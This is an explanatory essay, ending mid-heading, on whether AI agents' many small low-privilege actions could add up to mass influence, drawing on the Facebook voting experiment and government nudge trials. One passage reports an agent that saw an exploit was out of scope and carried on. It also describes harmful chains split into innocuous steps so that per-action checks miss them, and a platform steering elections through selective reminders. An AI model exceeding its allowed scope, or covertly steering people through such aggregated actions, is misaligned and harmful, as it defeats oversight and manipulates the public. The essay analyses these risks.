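# How many small, low-privilege actions can add up to large-scale influence

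## What low-privilege actions are and how their effects add up

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the loop in which developers run the model: the agent observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool, updates its memory, checks the outcome and repeats. Its tools might be a calendar, a mail account, a social media account or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). A low-privilege action, such as sending an invitation, posting a comment or calling a public API, needs only the access that anyone with an account has. It doesn't require an administrator's password or the authority to move money or run machinery.

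An agent differs from a person with an account in how many actions it can take. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, distinguishes an agent's tools from its autonomy. Tools define which actions the agent can take, while autonomy is how far it works without human direction and depends on how someone has configured it. So two agents can have the same permission to send email, but one will stop for approval before each message while the other sends ten thousand overnight. Agents that run without stopping for approval are already on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, included only those that can work with minimal human oversight towards a goal as broad as "make money".

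The question is whether acts that each look harmless can together steer many people or an important decision. "Steer" can mean three outcomes of very different weight. The first is changed behaviour in many people, which means that a measurable share of a population did something it would not otherwise have done. Experimenters can show this by comparing them with a holdout group, people left out at random. The second is a changed decision, which means that one identifiable vote, ruling or appointment came out differently. Showing this also requires knowing how the deciders reached it and how close it was. The third is lasting control, which means that a person, group or AI system can keep getting the outcomes it seeks after others have noticed and tried to stop it. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another, because a reminder can raise turnout across a country without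 changing who wins, and a campaign that wins one vote can lose the next.

### Four ways small acts combine

The simplest way for small actions to add up is breadth, where the same act reaches many people. The per-contact effect is the average change that one message, reminder or suggestion causes in the person who receives it. It can be too small to notice in any one person even when the aggregate effect, the combined result of all the acts, is large. Facebook's voting reminder to 61 million users is the best-known test of this. Reaching many people used to take a lot of labour, but agents remove most of that friction. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that many institutions rely on this friction without having planned to, since people could always submit hundreds of applications or filings but few had the time.

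An agent can also contact the same person repeatedly, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how later contacts can differ from the first. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and a request for information can become more persuasive once trust has developed. Details that someone disclosed for separate tasks can reveal much more in combination. The experimental evidence is weaker than the reasoning. In one study the paper cites, three weeks with a sycophantic AI (one that agrees too readily) affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In another, a four-week trial of chatbot use, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the trial did not randomise the amount of use, so people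 who were already struggling may have used it more.

Small actions can also add up in sequence, when each step prepares the next. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example from fraud in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An attacker uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal information, write each of them a tailored email, and exploit accounts with the passwords they send back. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That seems too generous to the last one, but the other three are ordinary marketing. The harm comes from the combination, which exists only in the attacker's own code. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from an attacker. A per-action check, which approves or blocks each act without counting earlier ones, has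 the same limitation.

Effects in a sequence need not add up smoothly, either. Großmann imagines a small hacking group that would normally give up on a target running unfamiliar software. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets logs and adapts existing code, all of which is permissible. The group might still be stuck with only one of these kinds of help, but all three together may get it past the threshold at which a break-in becomes feasible.

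Finally, influence spreads from person to person, producing indirect effects, which are changes in people who were not contacted themselves but were influenced by someone else. Li and colleagues cite research on social networks in which positive feedback on a post expressing moral outrage made its author more likely to express outrage again. A "like" is among the lowest-privilege actions, and here it changes what a person writes next, which other people then read. Influence can also spread without anyone intending it. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites studies that found the typical wording of language models in human speech and writing.

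Person-to-person spread may matter less in future, however, because an operator who can reach everyone directly has little need for it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) raises the possibility that people will become insulated from one another's influence as AI companions make up more of their relationships. They would also become more open to influence from AI systems, including coordinated manipulation through centrally controlled agents.

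### What works against them

Much of what looks like an aggregate effect can turn out not to be one. The most common reason is displacement, which means that people do the same thing at another time or place and the total stays the same. For example, someone who gets vaccinated at a clinic after receiving its reminder may have been about to get the same vaccine at a pharmacy. Trials of such reminders therefore have to count vaccinations everywhere.

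Effects also fade. A change that an experimenter measures the next morning may be gone in a month. This matters a great deal if the aim was to change people's opinions, but hardly at all if it was to get them to a polling station. Later messages also have less effect, because the early ones have moved the people who were easy to move, and the rest have already refused or stopped reading. Feedback between a person and a system doesn't always build on itself either. Li and colleagues stress that other experiences can weaken such a spiral, and that a later reply can correct an earlier mistake.

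Opponents can send messages with the same tools, but the two sides may not cancel out. Li and colleagues warn, based on evidence from social media, against assuming that exposure to a competing view improves matters, because it can push people further apart. The remaining obstacle for the operator is detection, which is harder to avoid in a broad campaign because ten million messages give ten million people a chance to complain and leave many similar traces. An operator can vary the wording and slow the pace, but will then reach fewer people.

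### A formula for the net effect

A short formula holds most of this together:

net people moved = N × e × (1 + k) × (1 − d)

N is the number of people the agents contact, and e is the effect per contact. k is the number of people moved indirectly for each person moved directly, and d is the share of the apparent effect that is only displacement.

In an invented example, agents contact 10 million people and each contact has an effect of 0.4 percentage points, so 40,000 people do something they would otherwise not have done. With k = 1, each of them brings along one more person, which makes 80,000. With d = 0.5, half of those people only did sooner, or somewhere else, what they were going to do anyway, which leaves 40,000.

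Because the terms multiply, an error in any one of them carries through to the result. A large error is most likely in k, since influence can travel more than one step. If each person who moves then moves r others on average, and so on, the total for each original person is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. Subtracting the original person gives k = r/(1 − r). An r of 0.5 gives the k of 1 in the example, but an r of 0.8 gives a k of 4 and a net result of 100,000. Once r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the spread stops only when too few people are left to reach.

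The formula has no separate terms for fading, saturation, opposing messages or detection. Because effects fade, e depends on when it is measured. Saturation lowers e as the campaign grows, so a value measured in a small trial should not be multiplied by the population of a whole country, or by the number of messages when the same people receive them all. Detection reduces N. An opposing campaign has its own total, which must be subtracted. Because e is an average, some people may also have moved in the opposite direction.

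An effect of 0.4 percentage points is also hard to measure. If about half of the people would have acted anyway, an experimenter needs roughly 245,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Most experiments are far smaller, so an ordinary trial could miss an effect large enough to move 40,000 people.

Whether changing the behaviour of 40,000 people changes an outcome depends on what they do and where. Suppose one side is set to lose a referendum by 30,000 votes. If 40,000 people who would have stayed at home all vote for that side, it wins. If 40,000 people switch to it from the other side, the margin moves by 80,000, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. But if the message only reminds people to vote, and the 40,000 new voters split 52 to 48 in favour of the losing side, that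 side gains a net 1,600 votes and still loses.

If an election is decided by half a million votes, 40,000 votes don't change the result. Spread evenly over 400 districts, they come to 100 in each, which matters only in a district that was nearly tied. Many decisions are not made by popular vote. A court may ignore 40,000 changed minds, and changing one mind on a committee of nine can be enough to change its decision, though no population survey would detect it. The formula also doesn't account for lasting control. To keep control, someone who moved 40,000 people once would have to do it again against opponents who now expect it, or use the first success to change the rules.

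### Three sources of steering

Someone or something has to steer all these actions in the same direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and the sources of steering fall into roughly the same groups.

A person may direct the agents, in which case the intention is human. Organisers who try to sway opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind the attempt are running an influence operation. Charities and health services that sign their messages use the same tools.

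An agent may pursue an aim that its users and developers did not intend. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the exploit fell outside its intended scope but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". This is good evidence that an agent can recognise a limit and still cross it, but weaker evidence that agents use low-privilege actions to pursue their own aims. The agent was still trying to finish a task, and breaking into a computer system is not a low-privilege action.

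Small effects can also add up without anyone intending it. When millions of people use copies of one slightly biased model, every copy pushes the same way. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a 1 per cent bias per interaction towards telling users what they want to hear becomes a measurable loss of accurate information across a population. The paper describes these nudges as compounding, but their effects mostly just add up. They would compound only if one biased answer made the next more biased or more persuasive. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative and has not been measured. The mechanism is still plausible. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* cites recent experiments in which biased AI tools influenced collective judgement.

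Interactions between agents can also produce a bias that none of them had at the start. In a study of opinion dynamics that Großmann describes, each agent had a default position, and pressure to conform could drive the whole population to the opposite one. In another study, organisations of agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents built from the same models, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither study established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

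The source of the steering matters to anyone trying to stop it. An influence operation has an operator who can be traced through accounts and payments. A shared tilt leaves no such trail, because the copies never coordinated and each one was answering its own user. Grey and Segerie caution that many real cases mix the causes. For example, a person who discovers a tilt in a popular model can exploit it without having put it there.

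### Could small disruptions build up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis of how AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Smaller disruptions gradually wear down the resilience of economic, political and military systems, until a trigger that a healthy society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead imagines a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The paper compares the accumulative process to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major effect.

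Kasirzadeh divides the process into stages drawn from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place and spreads along connections, as a single trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. It grows because one system's faulty output becomes another's input or because the disturbance feeds back on itself. At some threshold, the whole system shifts abruptly into a different state.

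A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the stages. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have become part of networks for attacking infrastructure, surveillance is everywhere, and nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, and governments cannot organise a joint response because years of disinformation have destroyed trust. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

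Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This establishes that shocks now travel further, but not that recovery fails, and economies did recover from the pandemic. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason to build monitoring that looks for early warnings and critical thresholds. This is a reasonable research programme, but the paper leaves the value of those thresholds to later work, and until someone supplies them it is hard to know what observation would count against the hypothesis.

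The disruptions in the 2040 scenario include bioterrorism and mass unemployment, and the trigger is an overt attack. The scenario therefore illustrates how serious harms could weaken a society, but not how harmless, low-privilege actions such as invitations or comments could add up to control.

Li and colleagues, writing in October 2026, build on Kasirzadeh but start from much smaller events. Their example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the replies may make any other view of the quarrel harder to consider. They coin the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. It arises because safety assessments look at vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. The specific error they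 describe is concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because no sampled reply was unacceptable.

Li and colleagues base their argument from social media on feedback (what people see affects what they choose to see next) and on differences between people. In one study of adolescents, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little change for the rest, which an average would hide. Li and colleagues suggest that conversational AI could tighten the feedback, since it writes new replies to fit the user, infers personal circumstances from conversation, may remember earlier sessions and serves many parts of a person's life at once. They present this as a hypothesis and say that the evidence from social media does not prove it. No one has yet shown how the small acts they describe, which may harm users, could lead to the catastrophe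 of large disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes.

### The "normal technology" reply

Narayanan and Kapoor respond directly to Kasirzadeh. They expect AI to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through institutions that keep humans in control of important decisions. They therefore think gradual social harms, such as rising inequality and the erosion of trust, deserve more attention than a sudden takeover, so they agree with much of Kasirzadeh's accumulative picture. But Kasirzadeh's scenario still depends heavily on cyberattackers and similar actors, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They also judge these risks "unlikely to be existential", though still extremely serious.

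The reply is that institutions can absorb the shocks if governments build resilience before the harm arrives, by protecting the free press, setting up early-warning systems and requiring reports of incidents. Resilience, in the definition they borrow, is a system's capacity to go through shocks and keep essentially the same function and identity. Their follow-up essay of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. By May 2026, they were calling governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

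The best historical example in the 2026 essay is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. Society responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, without having to restrict access to computers. Society did absorb these attacks, but the victims knew at once that something was wrong, whereas a population whose opinions have shifted slightly would not.

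The strongest rejoinders concern the capacity for repair itself. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that the most consequential AI failure may be the erosion of the means by which people and institutions detect, contest and correct error, the same means that were supposed to limit the harm. Großmann accepts that people and institutions mediate the effects of AI, but points out that institutions change in response to what AI makes possible and profitable, and that those changes can bring systemic risks of their own.

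*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, noted that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, found that AI-generated content can measurably change beliefs in experiments, but that there was still little evidence of it manipulating people at scale. These findings are some evidence against large, crude operations, which tend to leave traces. They are much weaker evidence against many small actions that each push slightly in the same direction, because the societal effects of AI are diffuse and difficult to study, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges.

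## One voting reminder shown to 61 million Facebook users

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, almost every American adult who opened Facebook saw a reminder to vote at the top of the page. Political scientists at the University of California, San Diego, and researchers at Facebook ran the reminder as an experiment and published the results in 2012 as *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues).

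The researchers randomly assigned users to three groups. The first group, 60,055,176 people, saw the "social message", a box that encouraged them to vote. It had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a counter of how many users had pressed the button, and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had pressed it. The second group, 611,044 people, saw the same box without the friends' pictures. The control group, 613,096 people, saw no message. The groups were unequal because Facebook wanted to encourage as many people as possible to vote, according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*.

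Pressing "I Voted" is weak evidence of having voted. About 4 per cent of the users who said they had voted had not, according to *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout*, a university press release (Kiderra, 2012). The researchers therefore obtained public records from 13 states, which list who voted but not for whom. Facebook did not want anyone to link a particular user to a particular vote, so the team used a method described in *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013). They turned each registered voter's name and birth date into a code, used the codes to sort voters into groups of five, and gave Facebook only the number in each group who had voted. Facebook sorted its users by the same codes, which put each user who was registered to vote in the same group as their own voter record.

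One round of grouping reveals little about any one person, but over dozens of rounds with new groups, voters land in high-turnout groups slightly more often than by chance. That was enough to classify matched users as voters or abstainers with about 95 per cent accuracy. The team matched 6.3 million people, about a tenth of the users in the experiment. If the remaining errors are unrelated to who saw the message, they should make any real difference in turnout between the experimental groups look slightly smaller.

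### What the friends' faces added

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the social message than in the control group. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the plausible range is roughly 0.06 to 0.72 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group, and only about 63,000 people in the control group would have had a matching voter record, so having 60 million people in the other group doesn't help much.

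Turnout was the same among users shown the box without faces as in the control group, but the standard error was 0.28 points, so this comparison could have missed an effect as large as 0.39 points. Comparing the two boxes directly gives better evidence that the faces mattered, because the box with faces raised turnout by 0.39 points more than the box without them.

James Fowler, who led the study, attributed the difference to social influence. In Kiderra's account, he credited the turnout to "the person attached to" the button rather than to the button itself. This is plausible, since most people who use Facebook on election day can learn about the election in many other places, but not which of their friends have voted. National Geographic pointed out another possible explanation, that people pay more attention to any box with faces in it. The experiment can't distinguish between the two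 because no group saw strangers' faces.

### Why 60 million messages moved only 60,000 people directly

An effect of 0.39 points on 60 million people comes to about 234,000 votes. National Geographic did this sum with 61 million users and got 238,000. But Bond and colleagues estimated that the message moved only about 60,000 people directly. The calculation appears in a follow-up study of the 2012 election, *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), which used the same method:

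votes moved directly = effect × matched users who received the message ÷ share of US voter records obtained

For 2010, this is 0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40, or about 60,000. The 13 states had about 40 per cent of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.40 scales the 6.2 million up to an effective N of 15.5 million for the whole country.

The method counts the effect on everyone without a matching record as zero. Many of these users were not registered, and in most states an election-day reminder came too late for them to register. Others were registered but used a nickname on Facebook or had a typing error in their records, and the message may have led some of them to vote too. The estimate of 60,000 is conservative in this respect, whereas the estimate of 234,000 assumes that every adult user was a registered voter who responded like the matched ones. Sampling error alone puts the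 60,000 estimate anywhere from about 9,000 to 110,000.

### The larger effect through close friends

The indirect estimate is much larger. Users had 149 Facebook friends on average, and Bond and colleagues defined "close friends" as the top fifth of these friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site, about ten per user. For each close friend who received the social message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Over all of a user's close friends, this came to about 1.8 points, and 1.8 per cent of 15.5 million is about 280,000 votes.

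Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting, although they did make people more likely to press the "I Voted" button. A distant acquaintance may be enough to prompt someone to press a button but not to travel to a polling place, which takes more effort. Close friends are also more likely to live nearby and see each other in person, and Bond and colleagues think it plausible that this face-to-face contact accounts for some of the effect.

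In the formula for the net effect, k is 280,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 4.7. Displacement should be close to zero, because the records include a vote however and whenever the person cast it. The net effect is therefore 15.5 million × 0.0039 × (1 + 4.7), or about 340,000 extra votes. That was 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population, or nearly 0.4 per cent of the people who voted.

This k doesn't transfer easily to other campaigns, because 98 per cent of the users in this experiment received the social message. Most of the 280,000 therefore saw the reminder themselves and also had friends who saw it. An operator who reaches one person in a hundred can't assume that each person prompted to act will lead 4.7 others to do the same.

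### Doubts about the indirect estimate

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told National Geographic that effects of a tenth or a hundredth of a percentage point sounded "like zero to me" and were no larger than those of recent news or political advertising. Fowler replied that the effects came from a single message and added up across millions of people. Random assignment also partly answers the objection, because news and advertising reached all the groups alike. Gelman also worried that searching a huge dataset for small, statistically significant effects turns up results that don't replicate. That concern applies especially to the close-friend result, because Bond and colleagues acknowledged that their cut-off for a close friend was arbitrary.

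A more technical objection concerns how the researchers ruled out chance. They kept the friendships and votes fixed, randomly reshuffled which users had received the message, and recalculated the friend effect many times. In 95 per cent of the reshuffles it fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the observed 0.224 looked too large to be luck. But keeping the votes fixed makes sense only if the message changed nobody's vote, and the researchers had already concluded that it changed some recipients' votes. Taylor and Eckles (2017) pointed out this mistake in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* and cited work showing that such tests can produce far too many false positives.

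The remedy comes from *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015). The analyst chooses a set of "focal" people whose behaviour will be analysed, keeps their message status fixed, and reshuffles everyone else's. Any direct effect of the message on the focal people then stays the same in every reshuffle, while their friends' message status varies.

Bond and colleagues had reported simulations in which their original method kept false positives low. The error may also be small here, because the direct effect that the test ignored was only 0.39 points. But the published 280,000 relies on the older test, and it would be imprecise anyway. If the error around 0.224 is about as wide as the range from the reshuffles, the true number could be between about 60,000 and 500,000.

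### The 2012 follow-up

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. They expected a smaller effect because campaigns were already heavily targeting the few people who don't vote. This time they assigned the banner at the top of the page separately from the stories about friends' voting further down in the news feed. They compared 14.5 million matched users assigned to both with 150,000 assigned to neither.

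Turnout was 74.08 per cent in the first group and 73.91 per cent in the second, a difference of 0.17 points that was not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, which removes much of the noise, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with a range of 0.03 to 0.44.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points (adjusted) |
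| Matched users assigned the message | 6.2 million | 14.5 million |
| Votes moved directly | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Close friends per user | about 10 | about 5 |
| Effect per close friend | 0.224 points | 0.10 points |
| Votes moved through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| k | 4.7 | 2 |

The direct effects measured in 2010 and 2012 are not quite comparable. The 2010 analysis compared only users who logged in. Doing the same in 2012 would have been misleading, because Facebook's phone app also sent notifications to some users in the banner group, which drew extra people to the site. The researchers instead included everyone they could match, even people who never saw the banner. Adjusted for the inclusion of those people, the 2012 effect was about 0.35 points, close to the 2010 figure.

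Jones and colleagues used the corrected test for the indirect effect, as their *Supporting Information for Social Influence and Political Mobilization* explains. The effect of close friends' banners was larger than chance would explain, while the feed stories had no detectable effect on friends. This answers the technical objection well, at least for 2012, but it is a weaker answer to Gelman because the simplest comparison missed significance and the definition of a close friend had changed from the top fifth of friendships to the top tenth. The evidence for a direct effect of a few tenths of a point looks fairly solid, as does the evidence for some indirect effect, but the value of k is much less certain.

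### A trivial message from a powerful position

The experiment is good evidence that a tiny effect per contact can change the behaviour of many people, but it doesn't show that an AI agent with ordinary access could do the same. Although anyone with a Facebook account could have written the reminder, placing it was not a low-privilege action. Only Facebook could put it at the top of the page for 60 million people on the same day, with the faces of each person's friends.

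An agent using ordinary accounts with 149 friends each would need about 400,000 accounts, with no friends in common, to match Facebook's reach. Real people would have to accept all those friend requests. Even then, the agent would be at best a distant acquaintance, and distant acquaintances had no detectable effect on voting.

Advertising is an easier route, but an outside advertiser can't add friends' faces to a message without the platform's help. An ordinary ad is therefore closer to the version that had no measurable effect. David Nickerson, a political scientist then at the University of Notre Dame, used results from the message with faces to estimate for National Geographic that 1,000 such ads would produce about three votes, or $6.67 per vote at 2 cents an ad. At that price, 60,000 votes would cost $400,000. Email looks no better than ordinary ads. Bond and colleagues cite a review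 of earlier experiments that found email appeals to vote ineffective.

An agent could instead contact fewer people and get a larger share of them to vote. With 1 million contacts, it would need to raise turnout among them by 6 percentage points to produce 60,000 votes directly. Bond and colleagues write that most ways of contacting voters raise turnout by 1 to 10 points, if they work at all, and the strongest tend to involve face-to-face contact or social pressure. The agent's operator would also need voting records and a large holdout group to find out whether the campaign had worked. A company with an AI assistant that hundreds of millions of people open every day is in a position much more like Facebook's.

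### Neutral and selective reminders

Bond and colleagues measured a change in people's behaviour, but not whether it changed the result of any election. They noted that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so small changes in turnout can matter. But 340,000 extra votes spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives would add only about 780 to each. If those voters split 52 to 48, the margin in each district would move by about 31 votes.

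A selective reminder would give one side a much larger advantage. The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* imagines Facebook predicting users' politics from their "likes" and withholding the reminder from supporters of the candidate Facebook opposes. If the reminder reached half as many people and produced 170,000 extra votes, nine in ten of them for the favoured side, that side would gain a net 136,000 votes nationally, ten times the 13,600 from the neutral reminder. Each message would still be a harmless reminder to vote, so checking messages one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. The users who never received it would have the most reason to complain, but they might not know it existed.

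A reminder can favour one side even if everyone receives it. In *Can Facebook influence an election result?*, Brand (2016) argues that party support varies with age and education, which may affect who sees the button and who responds to it. According to Kiderra, the researchers found no difference in effect between self-described liberals and conservatives. But an experiment that could barely measure the overall effect would easily miss a modest difference between two subgroups.

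Brand's stronger point is that once Facebook knows which version of the reminder helps which party, it can no longer choose between them neutrally. Brand says Facebook had individual users' voting information, which overlooks the researchers' efforts to hide it. But the average effect on each political group would be enough to show which party a version helps.

Facebook kept using the button. Nextgov's *Can Facebook's 'I Voted' Button Really Skew an Election?* (2014) reported that some users saw it only late in the afternoon in 2012. Such a delay would help one party if the other's supporters tend to vote earlier in the day. The Taipei Times (2014) reported that Facebook expected nearly 400 million people to see the message in elections around the world that year. In Iceland's 2017 parliamentary elections, only some users again saw the button, which the Icelandic data protection authority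 addressed in its *Opinion on political parties' use of social media before parliamentary elections*. These cases show that Facebook could use its position again at each election and that users had no easy way to tell a random experiment from a selective campaign, though they are not evidence that it favoured a party.

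## Government trials of reminders and other nudges

Governments have tested far more messages than Facebook's single, one-day voting reminder, mostly letters, emails and texts that need no special access to send. They call these messages nudges. The 2008 book *Nudge*, by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, defined a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that forbids nothing and doesn't significantly change incentives. By 2017, more than 200 government teams were working on nudges.

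*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) is the fullest record of what nudges achieve. Two of the largest American "nudge units", one that works with federal agencies and one that worked mainly with cities, gave DellaVigna and Linos the results of all their trials, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos kept the 126 randomised trials with a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome, which covered 23 million people. In one trial, a letter encouraged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. In another, a city sent postcards asking people to repair their homes.

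Nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In 26 trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. They show how this happens in a 2020 working paper with the same title. The median nudge in the journals went to 484 people, so the trial could reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 points or more. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a trial that small will usually find nothing significant, and when it does find something, luck has inflated the result. Researchers tend to write up the trials with significant results and shelve the rest. Among the journal papers, more than four times as many had a best result just above the threshold for statistical significance as just below it. DellaVigna and Linos estimate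 that a trial with no significant result had only a one in ten chance of being published. The nudge units, by contrast, tested their median nudge on about 10,000 people and recorded every result.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges themselves. Academics more often approached people in person, while the government units relied on letters and emails. A single paper can also distort a small sample of trials. In one experiment, telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same apparently tripled the organic share, from 25 to 76 per cent. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the result is doubtful, and dropping this paper alone cuts the journal average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

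For an AI agent that can only send messages, 1.4 percentage points is the better estimate, and even that may be too high. The senders were public agencies, often writing to people about existing business with the agency, and a stranger's email would probably have less effect. Still, a 1.4-point effect across 10 million people would change what 140,000 of them do, and each extra message costs almost nothing.

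### Vaccination reminders and displacement

Some of those 140,000 might have acted anyway, a little later or somewhere else. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured this displacement directly in *Scaling Nudges* by counting the same people's vaccinations in several ways.

Between February and April 2021, the Californian healthcare provider UCLA Health invited patients to get a COVID-19 vaccine. On the next weekday, it randomly assigned 187,134 patients who were still unvaccinated either to receive a text with a link for booking an appointment there or to join a holdout group. Saccardo and colleagues then checked UCLA Health's records and California's immunisation registry.

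| Vaccinations counted | Holdout group | Added by the reminder | Share of the original 2.8 points displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| At UCLA Health, within 4 weeks | 10.6% | 2.8 points | not measurable |
| Anywhere in California, within 4 weeks | 30.2% | 1.0 point | 64% |
| Anywhere in California, within 8 weeks | 38.8% | 0.5 points (not significant) | 82% |

For every 1,000 patients who got the text, UCLA Health gave 28 extra vaccinations. But 18 of those replaced vaccinations that patients would have had elsewhere within the same four weeks. Another five only happened sooner, since the holdout group had caught up on them by the eighth week. That leaves five, so d in the formula for the net effect is about 0.82. (The paper's introduction prints the last effect as 0.05 points, but the results section gives 0.5 and describes the effect as having halved.)

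The eight-week figure's p-value of 0.08 implies a plausible range from just below zero to about 1.1 points, so displacement could account for between about 60 per cent and all of the original effect.

Whether displacement counts as failure depends on what the sender wants. A health department that wants more people vaccinated should use the last row of the table. In a pandemic it might also care about the row above, because earlier vaccinations prevent infections. But a hospital that wants to draw patients from competitors can count all 2.8 points. The same holds for anyone using agents to steer people towards one shop, platform or news source, because they gain by taking people from rivals even if the total stays the same.

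Displacement also varies between trials. In a later trial with 314,824 patients, UCLA Health had no booster appointments and sent people to the pharmacy chain CVS instead. Saccardo and colleagues found no displacement, possibly because most people were already going to CVS.

They also looked for this pattern in 123 earlier nudge trials. Trials that counted only some of the ways people could take the intended action, such as getting vaccinated at one particular clinic, reported effects about 4 percentage points larger than trials that counted them all. Trials that stopped counting within a week reported effects about 7 points larger. These results agree with the vaccination trial but are weaker evidence, because they compare different nudges. Academics used such narrow measures more often than the government units did, which, along with selective publication, helps explain the gap between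 8.7 and 1.4 points.

### Why people already inclined to act respond most

UCLA Health's text reminder worked better on patients who had recently had a flu vaccination than on those who hadn't. It also worked better on patients in counties that voted Democratic in 2020 than on those in Republican counties, where it had little or no effect. Saccardo and colleagues suggest that a reminder removes small obstacles, such as forgetting or not getting round to booking. It does not remove a patient's distrust of the vaccine.

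In a simple model, people's inclination to act follows a bell curve, and everyone above some threshold acts. A reminder that raises everyone's inclination by a twentieth of a standard deviation changes what people do only if they were just below the threshold. If half the population would have acted anyway, the threshold is in the middle of the curve, where most people are clustered, and the reminder gets 2 more people in every 100 to act. If only 2 per cent would have acted anyway, the threshold is in the tail, where there are few people, and the same reminder gets about one more person in 400 to act.

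The 123 trials roughly fit this pattern. Effects grew as the share of people who acted without a nudge rose to about 30 per cent, then shrank beyond that, because a very eager group has few people left to persuade. The pattern helps explain some contradictory findings. A trial in Rhode Island found that similar texts had no effect on vaccination, but it began a month or two after every adult became eligible, when many willing people had already had the vaccine. Only 2 per cent of its holdout group got vaccinated during the study, against 31 per cent in the UCLA Health trial. J-PAL's *Providing Financial Incentives and Behavioral Nudges to Encourage Covid-19 Vaccine Uptake* reports that videos, a booking link and cash payments all failed to raise vaccination rates in another reluctant group, and that the payments lowered rates among older people and Trump supporters.

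Reminders are a poor way to get people to do what they don't want to do. That limits what an operator can achieve with them, but many campaigns, such as selective voting reminders, only need existing supporters to turn up, sign or complain.

An operator who knows what each person did last time can also tailor the message to that behaviour. A 2026 study of vaccination messages, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests reminding people who acted before and giving reasons to those who didn't. Reminders take little skill to write. Writing suitable reasons for each person used to take more work, but AI makes it easier.

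### The dispute over whether nudges work on average

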